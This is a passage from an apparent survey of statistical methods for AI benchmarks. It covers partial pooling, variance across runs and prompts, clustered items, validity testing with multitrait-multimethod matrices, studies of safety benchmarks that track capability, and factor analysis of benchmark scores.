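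### Small samples and nested data

Tests of AI agents often have few tasks, because solving a single one can cost hundreds of dollars. Their results also come in layers, with runs inside tasks, tasks inside topics, and topics inside domains such as coding or reasoning. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that the UK's AI Security Institute developed for such data. The method adds a term for each layer to the regression above. It is also Bayesian, which means that the analyst first states which values are plausible, in a *prior*, and then uses the results to update that prior.

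The main benefit is *partial pooling*, in which each group of tasks borrows information from the others. A simplified calculation shows the idea. Suppose that a system averages 70% across many topics, topics typically differ by 10 points, and one topic has only five tasks, all of which the system solves. Taken alone, the result is 100%. Partial pooling gives that result a weight of

0.1²/(0.1² + 0.7 × 0.3/5) = 0.19

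and gives the general average the rest, for an estimate of 76%. With 100 tasks, the weight would be 0.83 and the estimate would be 95%. Luettgau and colleagues say that such models remain stable with fewer than 20 results per evaluation.

In one demonstration of HiBayES, Luettgau and colleagues analysed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. They estimated its accuracy at 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. A plain average of all the answers would be about 78%, since most of the questions test reasoning. HiBayES placed overall performance midway between the two domains, with a wide interval. Whether the plain average is an overestimate, as Luettgau and colleagues believe, depends on the mix of questions the score is meant to represent. For a user who asks five reasoning questions for every coding question, 78% is about right. Two domains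 provide very little evidence about how much performance varies across domains, so the width of the overall interval must depend heavily on the prior.

Luettgau and colleagues answer the common objection that priors are subjective by pointing out that others can criticise a prior once it is stated. They recommend checking what results the prior implies before fitting the model. With ten runs per task, as in their analysis of the agent benchmark GAIA, it would also make sense to repeat the analysis with a different prior. According to the AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* announcement, the method worked well on GAIA tasks that models solved either always or never, which are difficult to handle with simpler statistics.

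### Different runs, different wording

An agent's score can vary widely between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. A system's score varied by between 2.2 and 6.0 points depending on the run. Two attempts at a task usually diverged within the first few percent of the text, and small early differences led to different solutions. A 2-point improvement measured from a single run may therefore be noise.

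Lowering the temperature, so that a model picks its words less randomly, does not reliably solve the problem. Bjarnason and colleagues still found standard deviations above 1.5 points at a temperature of zero. Miller shows that it can also make matters worse, using the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a normal temperature, B is 1/12 and W is 1/6, and repeated runs can average W away. At zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so W disappears but B triples to 1/4, which repeated runs cannot reduce.

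Scores also vary with the wording of the prompt. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed the questions in popular benchmarks without changing the correct answers. A single kind of change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases, and such changes accounted for up to half of the variance in a model's results. That share is an upper limit, because they ran each version only once and some of the variation must be chance. Typos and spacing errors lowered scores more than rephrasing did. Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, the worst typo or spacing change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points, and the worst paraphrase lowered it by 0.4. For GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, the drops were 9.3 and 5.7 points.

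*The Wording Effect* (2026) reports a larger gap, averaging 74.7 points for eight models on three benchmarks, between the share of questions a model got right under at least one phrasing and the share it got right under every phrasing. But this measure exaggerates the effect of wording. Suppose wording has no effect and a system has an 80% chance of success on each of ten attempts. It will have an 11% chance of getting a question right every time and will almost certainly get it right at least once, so the gap will be 89 points.

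*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of the reported prompt sensitivity to scoring programs that miss correct answers in an unexpected format. When a language model graded the answers instead, scores varied much less between prompt templates. This does not necessarily conflict with *Brittlebench*, since Romanou and colleagues also found that most models coped well with paraphrases. Typos differ from paraphrases because they make the question itself harder to read.

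Newer models may answer more consistently. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked models to choose between a sure payment and a gamble. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, the answers depended less on chance and on how the researchers asked. GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash hardly varied. Claude Opus 5 varied more (the paper's text describes it as the most stable, but its table shows the reverse). However, a model can settle this one simple choice by calculating the average payoff, so consistency there is weak evidence about accuracy on hard questions.

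An evaluator can treat prompts as a sample too. If a typical change of prompt moves the whole score by 2 points, a single-prompt test with the earlier sampling error of 2.6 points has a total error of √(2.6² + 2²), or about 3.3. Using four prompts reduces the total to about 2.8. Using 100 times as many questions with one prompt still leaves an error of about 2 points, although the usual formula would give an error of 0.3. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found this pattern in tests that use LLM judges. Ignoring the choice of prompt and judge made standard errors 53–70% too small, and the confidence intervals became less trustworthy as the number of items grew.

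### When the sampling assumptions fail

Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed had been built with random or stratified sampling (drawing separately from each category). *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) shows how other ways of selecting items can bias a score. In an experiment with AI responses that people had accepted or rejected, the researchers selected rejected responses at about twice the rate of accepted ones, then analysed the sample as if it were random. Larger samples did not remove the bias, and far fewer than 95% of the 95% intervals contained the true value. For example, if people accept 70% of all responses, a sample selected this way will show an acceptance rate of about 54%.

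A set of related questions provides less information than the same number of unrelated ones. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) used GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of each school mathematics problem from a template by changing the details. A small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points on 100 problems from 100 templates, but 9.2 points on 100 problems from ten templates. 95% intervals that didn't account for the templates contained the true value only 51% of the time.

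A standard correction multiplies the squared error by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of questions per group and ρ (rho) is how strongly results within a group resemble one another. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.74, Qiu's estimate for GSM-Symbolic, this comes to 7.7, so 100 related questions are worth about 13 independent ones. Software tasks from the same project resemble one another much less. Qiu estimates that 40 SWE-bench tasks from two projects are worth about 26 tasks drawn at random.

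Miller recommends calculating standard errors by group whenever a benchmark has several questions about one text or several translations of one question. For DROP, a reading test, this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. But the method needs a reasonable number of groups. In Qiu's experiments, intervals from a related method, which resamples whole groups, were inadequate with ten templates and failed completely when all the tasks came from one project. Evaluators with too few groups can estimate ρ from other systems' published results.

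Wrong answer keys also affect every sample from the same process. If 5% of the keys are wrong, a perfect system will score 95%, and adding questions will only make that figure more precise. Stanford AI Lab puts the error rate in GSM8K as high as 5%. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used an IRT model to flag suspicious items, and 81% of the flagged items were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. Some of the errors came from older datasets that the benchmarks had reused. One model agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models, which suggests it may have learned the answer key.

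### A narrow interval around the wrong concept

Suppose an evaluator avoids all of these problems by using a random sample of independent questions, correct keys and a variety of prompts. The standard error then shows how much the score would change with another sample of the same kind. It depends on n, K, B and W, which are unrelated to the concept the benchmark is meant to measure, so every interval would stay the same if GPQA-Diamond's creators renamed it a test of scientific memory.

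The ability θ in an IRT model has the same limitation. It stands for whatever helps systems answer these questions, and an analyst who labels it "reasoning" makes a claim that fitting the model cannot test.

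## Do tests of the same concept agree with one another?

If a benchmark measures reasoning, systems that do well on it should also do well on other tests of reasoning, and their ranking should look less like their ranking on a test of something else, such as social bias. Measurement specialists call the first property *convergent validity* and the second *discriminant validity*. Kearns gives the example of mathematical reasoning, which developers measure with MATH, FrontierMath, AIME 2024, MathBench and other benchmarks. Unless scores on these benchmarks converge to some degree, there is little reason to think they reflect the same ability.

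Tests of different concepts can also agree too closely. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, re-examined some of R. L. Thorndike's 1936 figures comparing parts of a "social intelligence" test with parts of a mental alertness test. The social tests covered memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognising people's mental states. They correlated at 0.28 with one another on average, but at 0.33 with mental alertness tests that used a different kind of task. If social intelligence was a separate ability, these tests did not detect it.

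### Traits and methods

Campbell and Fiske describe every test as a "trait-method unit", because a score depends partly on the trait and partly on the method of measuring it. To separate the two, they propose measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table, the *multitrait-multimethod matrix*.

In one of their examples, a study from the 1930s, schoolchildren rated one another and took a word-association test. Their ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with the word-association measure of courtesy. Perhaps the children gave classmates they liked high ratings on every trait.

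Campbell and Fiske look for four things in a matrix:

1. Measures of the same trait by different methods correlate well above zero.
2. They correlate more strongly than measures that share neither trait nor method.
3. They also correlate more strongly than measures of different traits by the same method.
4. The traits relate to one another in much the same way whichever methods the tester uses.

The first is evidence of convergent validity, and the others are evidence of discriminant validity. The third is the hardest to satisfy, and most of the psychological data that Campbell and Fiske examined failed it.

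Here is an invented example for AI. An evaluator measures reasoning and fairness, each with a multiple-choice test and with written answers that an LLM judge grades. The two concepts themselves correlate at 0.3. To begin with, suppose that the concept accounts for 64% of the variance in each score, the method for 9%, and random error for 27%. If the methods are unrelated to each other and to the concepts, the correlations are:

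same concept, different method: 0.64

different concept, same method: 0.3 × 0.64 + 0.09 = 0.28

different concept, different method: 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.19

| Concept drives the scores | Reasoning, choice | Fairness, choice | Reasoning, written | Fairness, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, choice | 0.73 | | | |
| Fairness, choice | 0.28 | 0.73 | | |
| Reasoning, written | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.73 | |
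| Fairness, written | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.73 |

The diagonal holds the reliabilities, which are the correlations the evaluator would get by repeating each test in the same format. Now swap the two shares, so that the method accounts for 64% of the variance and the concept for 9%:

| Method drives the scores | Reasoning, choice | Fairness, choice | Reasoning, written | Fairness, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
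| Reasoning, choice | 0.73 | | | |
| Fairness, choice | 0.67 | 0.73 | | |
| Reasoning, written | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.73 | |
| Fairness, written | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

The reliabilities are the same in both tables, so repeating the tests would not reveal the problem. An evaluator with only the multiple-choice tests would see a correlation of 0.67 and might conclude that systems that reason well are also fair, even though most of that correlation would come from skill at multiple-choice questions.

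### Rankings and noise

Most studies of AI benchmarks compare rankings, using the *Spearman correlation*. The analyst ranks the systems on each test and correlates the ranks. With n systems and no ties, this is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/[n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a system's two ranks. If five systems rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one test and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on another, the squared differences add up to 4, and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Ranks let an analyst compare tests with different scales, but they also treat a gap of a tenth of a point like a gap of twenty.

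Two good tests of the same concept can disagree simply because both are noisy. The *attenuation formula* gives the size of the effect:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

If the true correlation is 0.9 and the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.9 × √0.4 = 0.57. An evaluator who knows the reliabilities can divide the observed correlation by √0.4 to recover the 0.9. The formula is for ordinary correlations and holds only approximately for rank correlations.

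A test's reliability depends on which systems take it. GPQA-Diamond scores have a standard error of about 2.6 points when used to estimate accuracy on similar questions in general. Among systems whose true accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, the reliability is 10²/(10² + 2.6²) = 0.94. Among leading systems with a standard deviation of 2 points, it is 0.37. Two such tests that measured the same ability would correlate at 0.94 in the first group and 0.37 in the second.

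The formula also assumes that the errors on the two tests are independent. If the same LLM judge grades both and tends to make the same mistakes, the correlation will be too high. Campbell and Fiske noticed this in their own data, where shared errors raised the correlations within a method and independent errors lowered those between methods, making their third requirement even harder to meet. Marsh et al. have since extended the matrix to latent correlations, which are estimates with the random error removed.

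### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

The broadest study of this kind in AI is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, which Desai and colleagues published in September 2026. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. The models with a published size ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters.

Few benchmark authors define their concepts in the same words, so the team grouped the benchmarks under 11 broader labels. For example, one benchmark's authors wrote about "safety discrimination capabilities" and another's about a "content safety dataset", and the team labelled both benchmarks as safety detection. The capability labels were reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation. The safety labels were refusal, over-refusal (turning down harmless requests), safety detection, ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour and bias.

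The team then dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings they did not trust. On four, the best model beat the median model by less than 5% of the scale. The other four ranked three models differently from HELM, an earlier large study that had used the same benchmarks. In bAbI, for instance, the team's prompt told models to answer with a single word, but the correct answer to 52 of the 1,000 questions was a two-step route such as "west north". On those questions, 47 of the models scored zero, probably because they followed the one-word instruction. Three models are not many for such a check, but the models' answers supported its result.

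That left 48 benchmarks for the comparison of rankings. Two tests of the same capability generally agreed well, and their correlation was on average 0.29 higher than the correlation between two tests of the same safety concept. For refusal, safety detection and bias, many pairs had correlations near zero or below it, so a buyer who chose a model by its rank on one bias benchmark might have chosen a different model using another bias benchmark.

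The team also looked at individual answers on 37 of the benchmarks, which score each answer as right or wrong. They used the simple IRT model, which predicts success from a system's ability and a question's difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted a shared version of the model, which gave each system a single ability for both benchmarks, and a separate version, which gave it a separate ability for each. They fitted both versions to 80% of the answers and predicted the other 20%, for each of ten random splits.

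They judged the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen wrong one. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, estimating a separate ability for each should improve the predictions little.

| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Same capability concept | 0.012 |
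| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

These differences are small. A gain of 0.032 means the separate version correctly ordered about three more of every hundred right-and-wrong pairs. Still, this gain was well over twice the gain for capability tests, which is consistent with the rankings.

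### Reasoning and knowledge

The capability tests had the opposite problem. Two tests with different labels correlated as strongly as two with the same label, except for summarisation, which stood apart. If reasoning and knowledge were separate abilities, pairs with one test of each should have gained the most from separate estimates. They gained 0.011, less than pairs of reasoning tests.

The correlation across the 53 models does not establish that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in a language model, because differences in general ability could produce it. Similarly, in a school with pupils aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates strongly with reading ability because older children have larger feet and read better. The models differ at least as much in size and training as those pupils do in age, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general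 ability. Reasoning and knowledge might be less closely related among models of similar overall strength.

The way the team ran the tests may have mattered too. On multiple-choice questions, they told models to reply only with a letter and limited the output to five tokens, which left most models no room to write out any working. On the MATH problems, they asked for the final answer alone. A reasoning test taken like this may depend more on what a model already knows. (GSM8K was an exception, since the prompt there allowed a short solution.)

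### Safety scores that follow capability

Tests of four safety concepts (ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour) correlated slightly more strongly with capability tests than with other safety tests, by an average of 0.04 when the signs of the correlations are ignored. But buyers may not learn much about safety from a safety score that rises and falls with general ability.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) had raised this worry two years earlier in *Safetywashing*. They combined 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, using a weighted sum that captured about 71% of the variation in the models' results. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between this score and the models' scores on each safety benchmark, where a higher score always meant safer behaviour.

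About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, while capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. But resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) correlated negatively with capability, at −0.28 to −0.43, and more capable models were also more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them.

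The title refers to presenting improved capability as improved safety. A larger model will probably score higher on TruthfulQA, so the company that trained it can announce progress on truthfulness without having done any safety research.

A high correlation does not prove that a test is invalid. Jacobs and Wallach ask only that two measures correlate no more than the relationship between their concepts warrants, and a model that knows more facts should repeat fewer misconceptions. Ren and colleagues accept that some safety properties may improve as models grow. They object mainly to using such scores as evidence that safety work has succeeded, and this objection is well founded because scale alone could have produced the same result.

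The choice of scoring rule can determine whether a benchmark measures something distinct from accuracy. Ren and colleagues tested calibration, meaning how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. They scored the same MMLU answers with the Brier score, which had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, and with root-mean-square calibration error, which had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, so across models it mostly reflects accuracy.

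*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared MMLU scores with two measures from R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and decides whether each was safe. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, correlated with MMLU scores at 0.71. The share of safe records that a model correctly called safe correlated with them at only 0.16.

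### Concept or format?

Desai and colleagues tested the effect of method more directly, using several bias benchmarks that report separate scores for gender and race. If "gender bias" is one property, the gender scores from different benchmarks should agree. They agreed much less than the gender and race scores from the same benchmark did, by 0.72 on average. The second of the two invented matrices shows the same pattern.

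The team then ran a regression across all pairs of the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks to see whether a shared concept or a shared score format better predicted a high correlation. They first divided the formats into multiple choice, free answers matched against a key, and free answers graded by an LLM judge. Both factors predicted higher correlations, with a coefficient of 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only between LLM judges and everything else, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058, so there was no sign that a shared concept predicted a higher correlation.

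The second result is weaker than it looks. According to the study's list, none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks uses an LLM judge, and all but one of the refusal benchmarks do, so it is hard to separate the effect of using an LLM judge from the effect of testing refusal. The exception, a multiple-choice refusal test, grouped with the other multiple-choice tests, which supports the team's interpretation, but it is only one benchmark. A proper multitrait-multimethod matrix would need reasoning tests with LLM judges and more refusal tests without them.

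In November 2026, Khan and Hadfield-Menell came closer to that design in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*. They gave the prompts from five benchmarks of harmful requests to 13 open models and graded every response with all five benchmarks' scoring systems. Each scoring system consisted of a judge model and its instructions, scale and threshold.

On prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, the benchmark's own scorer marked 97% of responses unsafe, while JailbreakBench's scorer marked 12% of the same responses unsafe. The first scorer marks almost any answer unsafe, while the second checks for specific harmful details. Changing the scorer generally moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did, with typical standard deviations of 15.5 points across scorers and 9.9 points across prompts. This held for 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call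 the comparison suggestive because their sample was small.

They also checked whether benchmarks agree about particular kinds of harm. The table gives average Spearman correlations for six of their ten categories.

| Category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Malware | 0.78 | 0.81 |
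| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Four of the ten categories had a higher figure in the first column than in the second, meeting Campbell and Fiske's third requirement, but the largest margin was only 0.03, which means very little with 13 models. It might be fairer to say that benchmarks agree about which models help with fraud or malware but hardly distinguish between the two, perhaps because a model that will help with one will usually help with the other. Three of the models had been modified to remove their tendency to refuse, and such extreme cases raise most of the correlations.

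The failure to agree is much clearer for privacy, politics and hate. Many of the disputed prompts are borderline, such as a question about how surveillance cameras can reveal private information. Some scorers penalise any substantive explanation, while others penalise only usable instructions. As a result, a company can't use a good overall harm score to support a claim about privacy, even if the overall scores from different benchmarks agree.

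### What does BBQ's accuracy measure?

Desai and colleagues also asked whether individual benchmarks carry the wrong label. Their main case was the Bias Benchmark for QA, which Parrish and colleagues introduced in *BBQ* (2021). It covers nine kinds of social bias, and its questions come in two versions. The ambiguous version does not give enough information to answer. In one example, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The options are John, Maria and "not answerable", and the correct answer is "not answerable". The disambiguated version adds the missing information, for instance that Maria lifts twice as much as John, so that one of the two names is correct.

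The benchmark has two scores, accuracy and a bias score. As *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026) explains, high accuracy on disambiguated questions is a sign of good comprehension, and low accuracy is not necessarily a sign of bias, since it doesn't show which wrong answers the model chose. The bias score does take this into account. *PakBBQ* (2025), which adapts the benchmark for Pakistan, gives the formulas:

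disambiguated questions: s = 2 × (biased answers / answers other than "unknown") − 1

ambiguous questions: s = (1 − accuracy) × [2 × (biased answers / answers other than "unknown") − 1]

A score of 1 means the model always gives the biased answer, 0 means it has no overall tendency, and −1 means it always goes against the stereotype.

Two models with the same accuracy can have different bias scores. Suppose each answers 100 ambiguous questions and gets 80 right. The first model follows the stereotype in all 20 of its mistakes, so its bias score is 0.2 × (2 × 20/20 − 1) = 0.2. The second follows the stereotype in ten of its mistakes and goes against it in the other ten, so its score is 0.2 × (2 × 10/20 − 1) = 0.

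*Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* treats low accuracy on ambiguous questions as a sign that a model associates groups with stereotypes. Desai and colleagues disagree because a model might also answer "John" to such a question when it reasons poorly. The arithmetic supports them, since a model that picked options at random would get only a third of the ambiguous questions right but still have a bias score close to zero.

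BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly, on average, with the reasoning benchmarks than with the other bias benchmarks, which favours the new label. The difference between the average absolute correlations was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23.

They averaged accuracy over both kinds of question, and earlier results from Ren and colleagues suggest that the disambiguated questions are responsible for the link. Scores on disambiguated questions correlated with general capability at 0.77, and scores on ambiguous ones at −0.37. The benchmark's creators included the disambiguated questions for comparison with the ambiguous ones, but Ren and colleagues note that developers have reported accuracy on the disambiguated questions as a safety result.

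A second bias benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, looked more like a test of knowledge, with a difference of 0.14. It gives a model details about a person, such as age, education, race and gender, asks it to predict whether that person earns more than $50,000, and penalises it if the predictions differ between groups. A model that knows more about existing inequality may make more unequal predictions and so score worse.

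The same method supported OR-Bench's label as a measure of over-refusal. Its scores correlated much more strongly with other over-refusal tests than with tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension, and the differences ranged from −0.62 to −0.52. So the method does not classify every safety benchmark as a capability benchmark.

Over-refusal also differed clearly from refusal. Models that turned down more harmful requests tended to turn down more harmless ones too, so their scores on the two concepts had an average correlation of −0.42. A single trait, caution, could produce this negative correlation. The IRT comparison cannot rule that out, because its shared version cannot represent an ability that raises scores on one test and lowers them on the other. The team reversed the scores for privacy and unsafe behaviour to avoid this problem, but does not mention doing so for refusal. Even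 if there is only one trait, buyers need both scores, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on refusal.

The other bias benchmarks agree poorly with one another, so BBQ accuracy could pass the relabelling test without closely resembling reasoning tests. It only had to resemble them more than it resembled the bias benchmarks. The result is therefore good evidence that BBQ accuracy measures bias poorly, but weaker evidence that it measures reasoning well. Its weakness as a bias measure is still a practical problem because some model releases include few or no other bias results. Desai and colleagues looked at 11 model releases from April 2025 to March 2026 and found that BBQ accuracy was the only bias result reported for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6.

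### No standard to compare with

Psychologists usually check a new test against an established one. Hardly any AI benchmark has been checked this way, so Desai and colleagues compared each benchmark with all the others said to measure the same concept. This avoids relying on a single doubtful benchmark, but all the benchmarks in a group can share a fault, as COMPAS and other tools that rely on arrest data do.

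Models are also not independent, because developers often train several on similar data. A correlation across eight models from one company may therefore rest on little more than one independent observation. Desai and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole families of models when they calculated their intervals. But they counted Qwen 1.5, Qwen 2, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 as four separate families, although Alibaba made them all, so the intervals may still be too narrow.

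A strong correlation across only a few models can arise by chance. Wang and colleagues first tested seven models and found a correlation of −0.64 between recognising safe records on R-Judge and refusing harmful tasks on another benchmark, AgentHarm, which suggested a trade-off between the two. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Leaving out one developer's models could also move the 18-model correlation to anywhere between −0.22 and 0.39, depending on the developer.

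The same study contains a more encouraging example. AgentHarm and a separate test of jailbreak resistance both measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so their scores ought to agree. They correlated at 0.72 after the team adjusted for general knowledge. The estimate is rough, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97 when the team resampled developers.

The main results of Desai and colleagues do not seem to depend on a particular generation of models. They repeated the analysis separately for models released before October 2024 and for later ones, and eight of their nine main results held in both halves. The gap in agreement between capability and safety tests was 0.38 among the newer models and 0.21 among the older ones. In the ninth result, for OR-Bench, the differences still favoured the over-refusal label, but with half as many models the interval included zero.

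Weak agreement may also result from the nature of the concept. If a concept is formative, meaning that its parts make it up instead of being effects of it, the parts need not correlate. Privacy may be such a concept, as the study's two benchmarks for it illustrate. ConfAIde compares a model's judgements about how sensitive information is with people's judgements, and PersonalInfoLeak tests whether a model reveals email addresses. A model could judge the sensitivity of medical secrets very well and still recite an email address from its training data. Both benchmarks might be valid, and a low correlation between them would be a reason to report two scores under more precise names.

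## What can covariance across benchmarks show about what they measure?

Comparing benchmarks two at a time soon becomes unwieldy, since 48 benchmarks make 1,128 pairs. Factor analysis is a way to study all the pairs together. The analyst supposes that a few latent variables, called *factors*, influence the scores, works out what correlations those factors would produce, and compares them with the observed correlations.

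### How factors produce correlations

The factor model is usually written like this:

Σ = ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ

Σ (sigma) is a table of the covariances that the model predicts between benchmarks, with each benchmark's own variance on the diagonal.

Λ (lambda) is a table of *loadings*, with a row for each benchmark and a column for each factor. Each loading is the strength of the link between a benchmark and a factor, like λ in X = λη + m + e. Λᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. It appears because the covariance of two benchmarks depends on the loadings of both.

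Φ (phi) holds the variances of the factors and the covariances between them.

Ψ (psi) is the remaining variance, which comes from random error and anything specific to one benchmark. Analysts normally assume that no two benchmarks share any of this variance, so the factors must account for all the covariance between benchmarks.

If every score and factor has a variance of 1, the covariances are correlations. With a single factor, two benchmarks then correlate at the product of their loadings, as in the reflective model. Three benchmarks with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 should therefore correlate like this:

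first and second: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

first and third: 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63

second and third: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

An analyst works backwards from the correlations to the loadings. For example, 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, the square of the first loading. But three correlations are just enough to determine three loadings, so the model would have fitted many other sets of three correlations equally well, and this fit is not evidence for the model.

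A fourth benchmark makes a test possible. If its loading is 0.6, it should correlate with the others at 0.54, 0.48 and 0.42, and the analyst now has six correlations to explain with four loadings. Suppose that the third and fourth benchmarks actually correlate at 0.70 instead of 0.42, while the other five correlations are as predicted. The extra 0.28 is a *residual correlation*, a sign that these two benchmarks share something that the others lack. Perhaps the same LLM judge grades both. A second factor with a loading of 0.53 on each of the two would account for it, since 0.53² is 0.28. (Real residuals are seldom so tidy, because the software adjusts all the loadings to spread the misfit around.)

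When there are several factors, the correlation between two tests also depends on how the factors correlate (Φ). If a mathematics test has a loading of 0.8 on reasoning, a history test has a loading of 0.7 on knowledge, and the two factors correlate at 0.5, the tests should correlate at 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.28.

### Choosing a model and checking its fit

In an *exploratory* analysis, the software estimates the loading of every benchmark on every factor, and the analyst names each factor after seeing which benchmarks load heavily on it. In a *confirmatory* analysis, the analyst decides beforehand which benchmarks belong to which factor and fixes the other loadings at zero. This is a stricter test because the data can contradict the analyst's theory.

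In exploratory factor analysis, the analyst also has to choose the number of factors. A common method, Horn's parallel analysis, generates random data of the same size and keeps only the factors that explain more variation than their counterparts in the random data.

Several indices then measure how well the model fits.

| Index | What it measures | Usual standard |
|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | Misfit, allowing for the model's complexity and the sample size | 0.06 or less is good, and up to 0.08 or 0.10 is acceptable |
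| CFI | Improvement over a model in which no benchmarks correlate | 0.95 or more is good, and 0.90 is sometimes acceptable |
| SRMR | Typical size of the residual correlations | 0.06 or less is good, and up to 0.08 or 0.10 is acceptable |
| AIC and BIC | How probable the model makes the data, with a penalty for each extra parameter | Lower is better, for models of the same data |

The indices can disagree about how many factors to use. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. The CFI was 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three, which favours three, but one version of parallel analysis recommended two, and the RMSEA never reached a good level. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues describe three factors but regard only "at least two" as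 robust, which is enough to rule out a single property called safety behind all eight benchmarks.

### Three early studies

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) carried out what they believed was the first study of this kind on language models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) looked for the abilities that psychologists distinguish in people. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, by Ruan and colleagues (2024), had the more practical aim of predicting how well stronger models would do on difficult tasks.

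| Study | Models | Tests | What they found | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning | 82% in total |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A general factor, and a weaker one for knowledge and reading | 66% by the general factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | Three principal components | 97% in total, about 80% by the first |

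The factors in Burnell and colleagues' study fit the data poorly (CFI 0.70, RMSEA 0.26), as they expected with only 29 language models. A second, Bayesian analysis grouped the tasks in much the same way. Better evidence for separate abilities comes from instruction tuning, which is extra training in following requests. Models with this training tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) but lower on language modelling, the ability to predict the next word (−0.50), and these opposite effects would be hard to explain with a single general ability. BBQ, the social bias test, had one of the highest loadings on the reasoning factor three years before Desai and colleagues questioned its label.

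Ilić and Gignac began with a confirmatory model of four abilities: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, domain knowledge, and reading and writing. It failed, giving negative estimates for some variances, which can't be negative. They then tried exploratory models with one and two factors, which also fitted badly. They finally accepted a model with a general factor, a narrower factor for knowledge and reading, and residual correlations between three pairs of tests. Two of these pairs had very similar results. European history and US history, for example, correlated at 0.97. They added the third residual correlation because the software indicated that it would improve the fit.

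The RMSEA of the final model can be checked by hand from the formula

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

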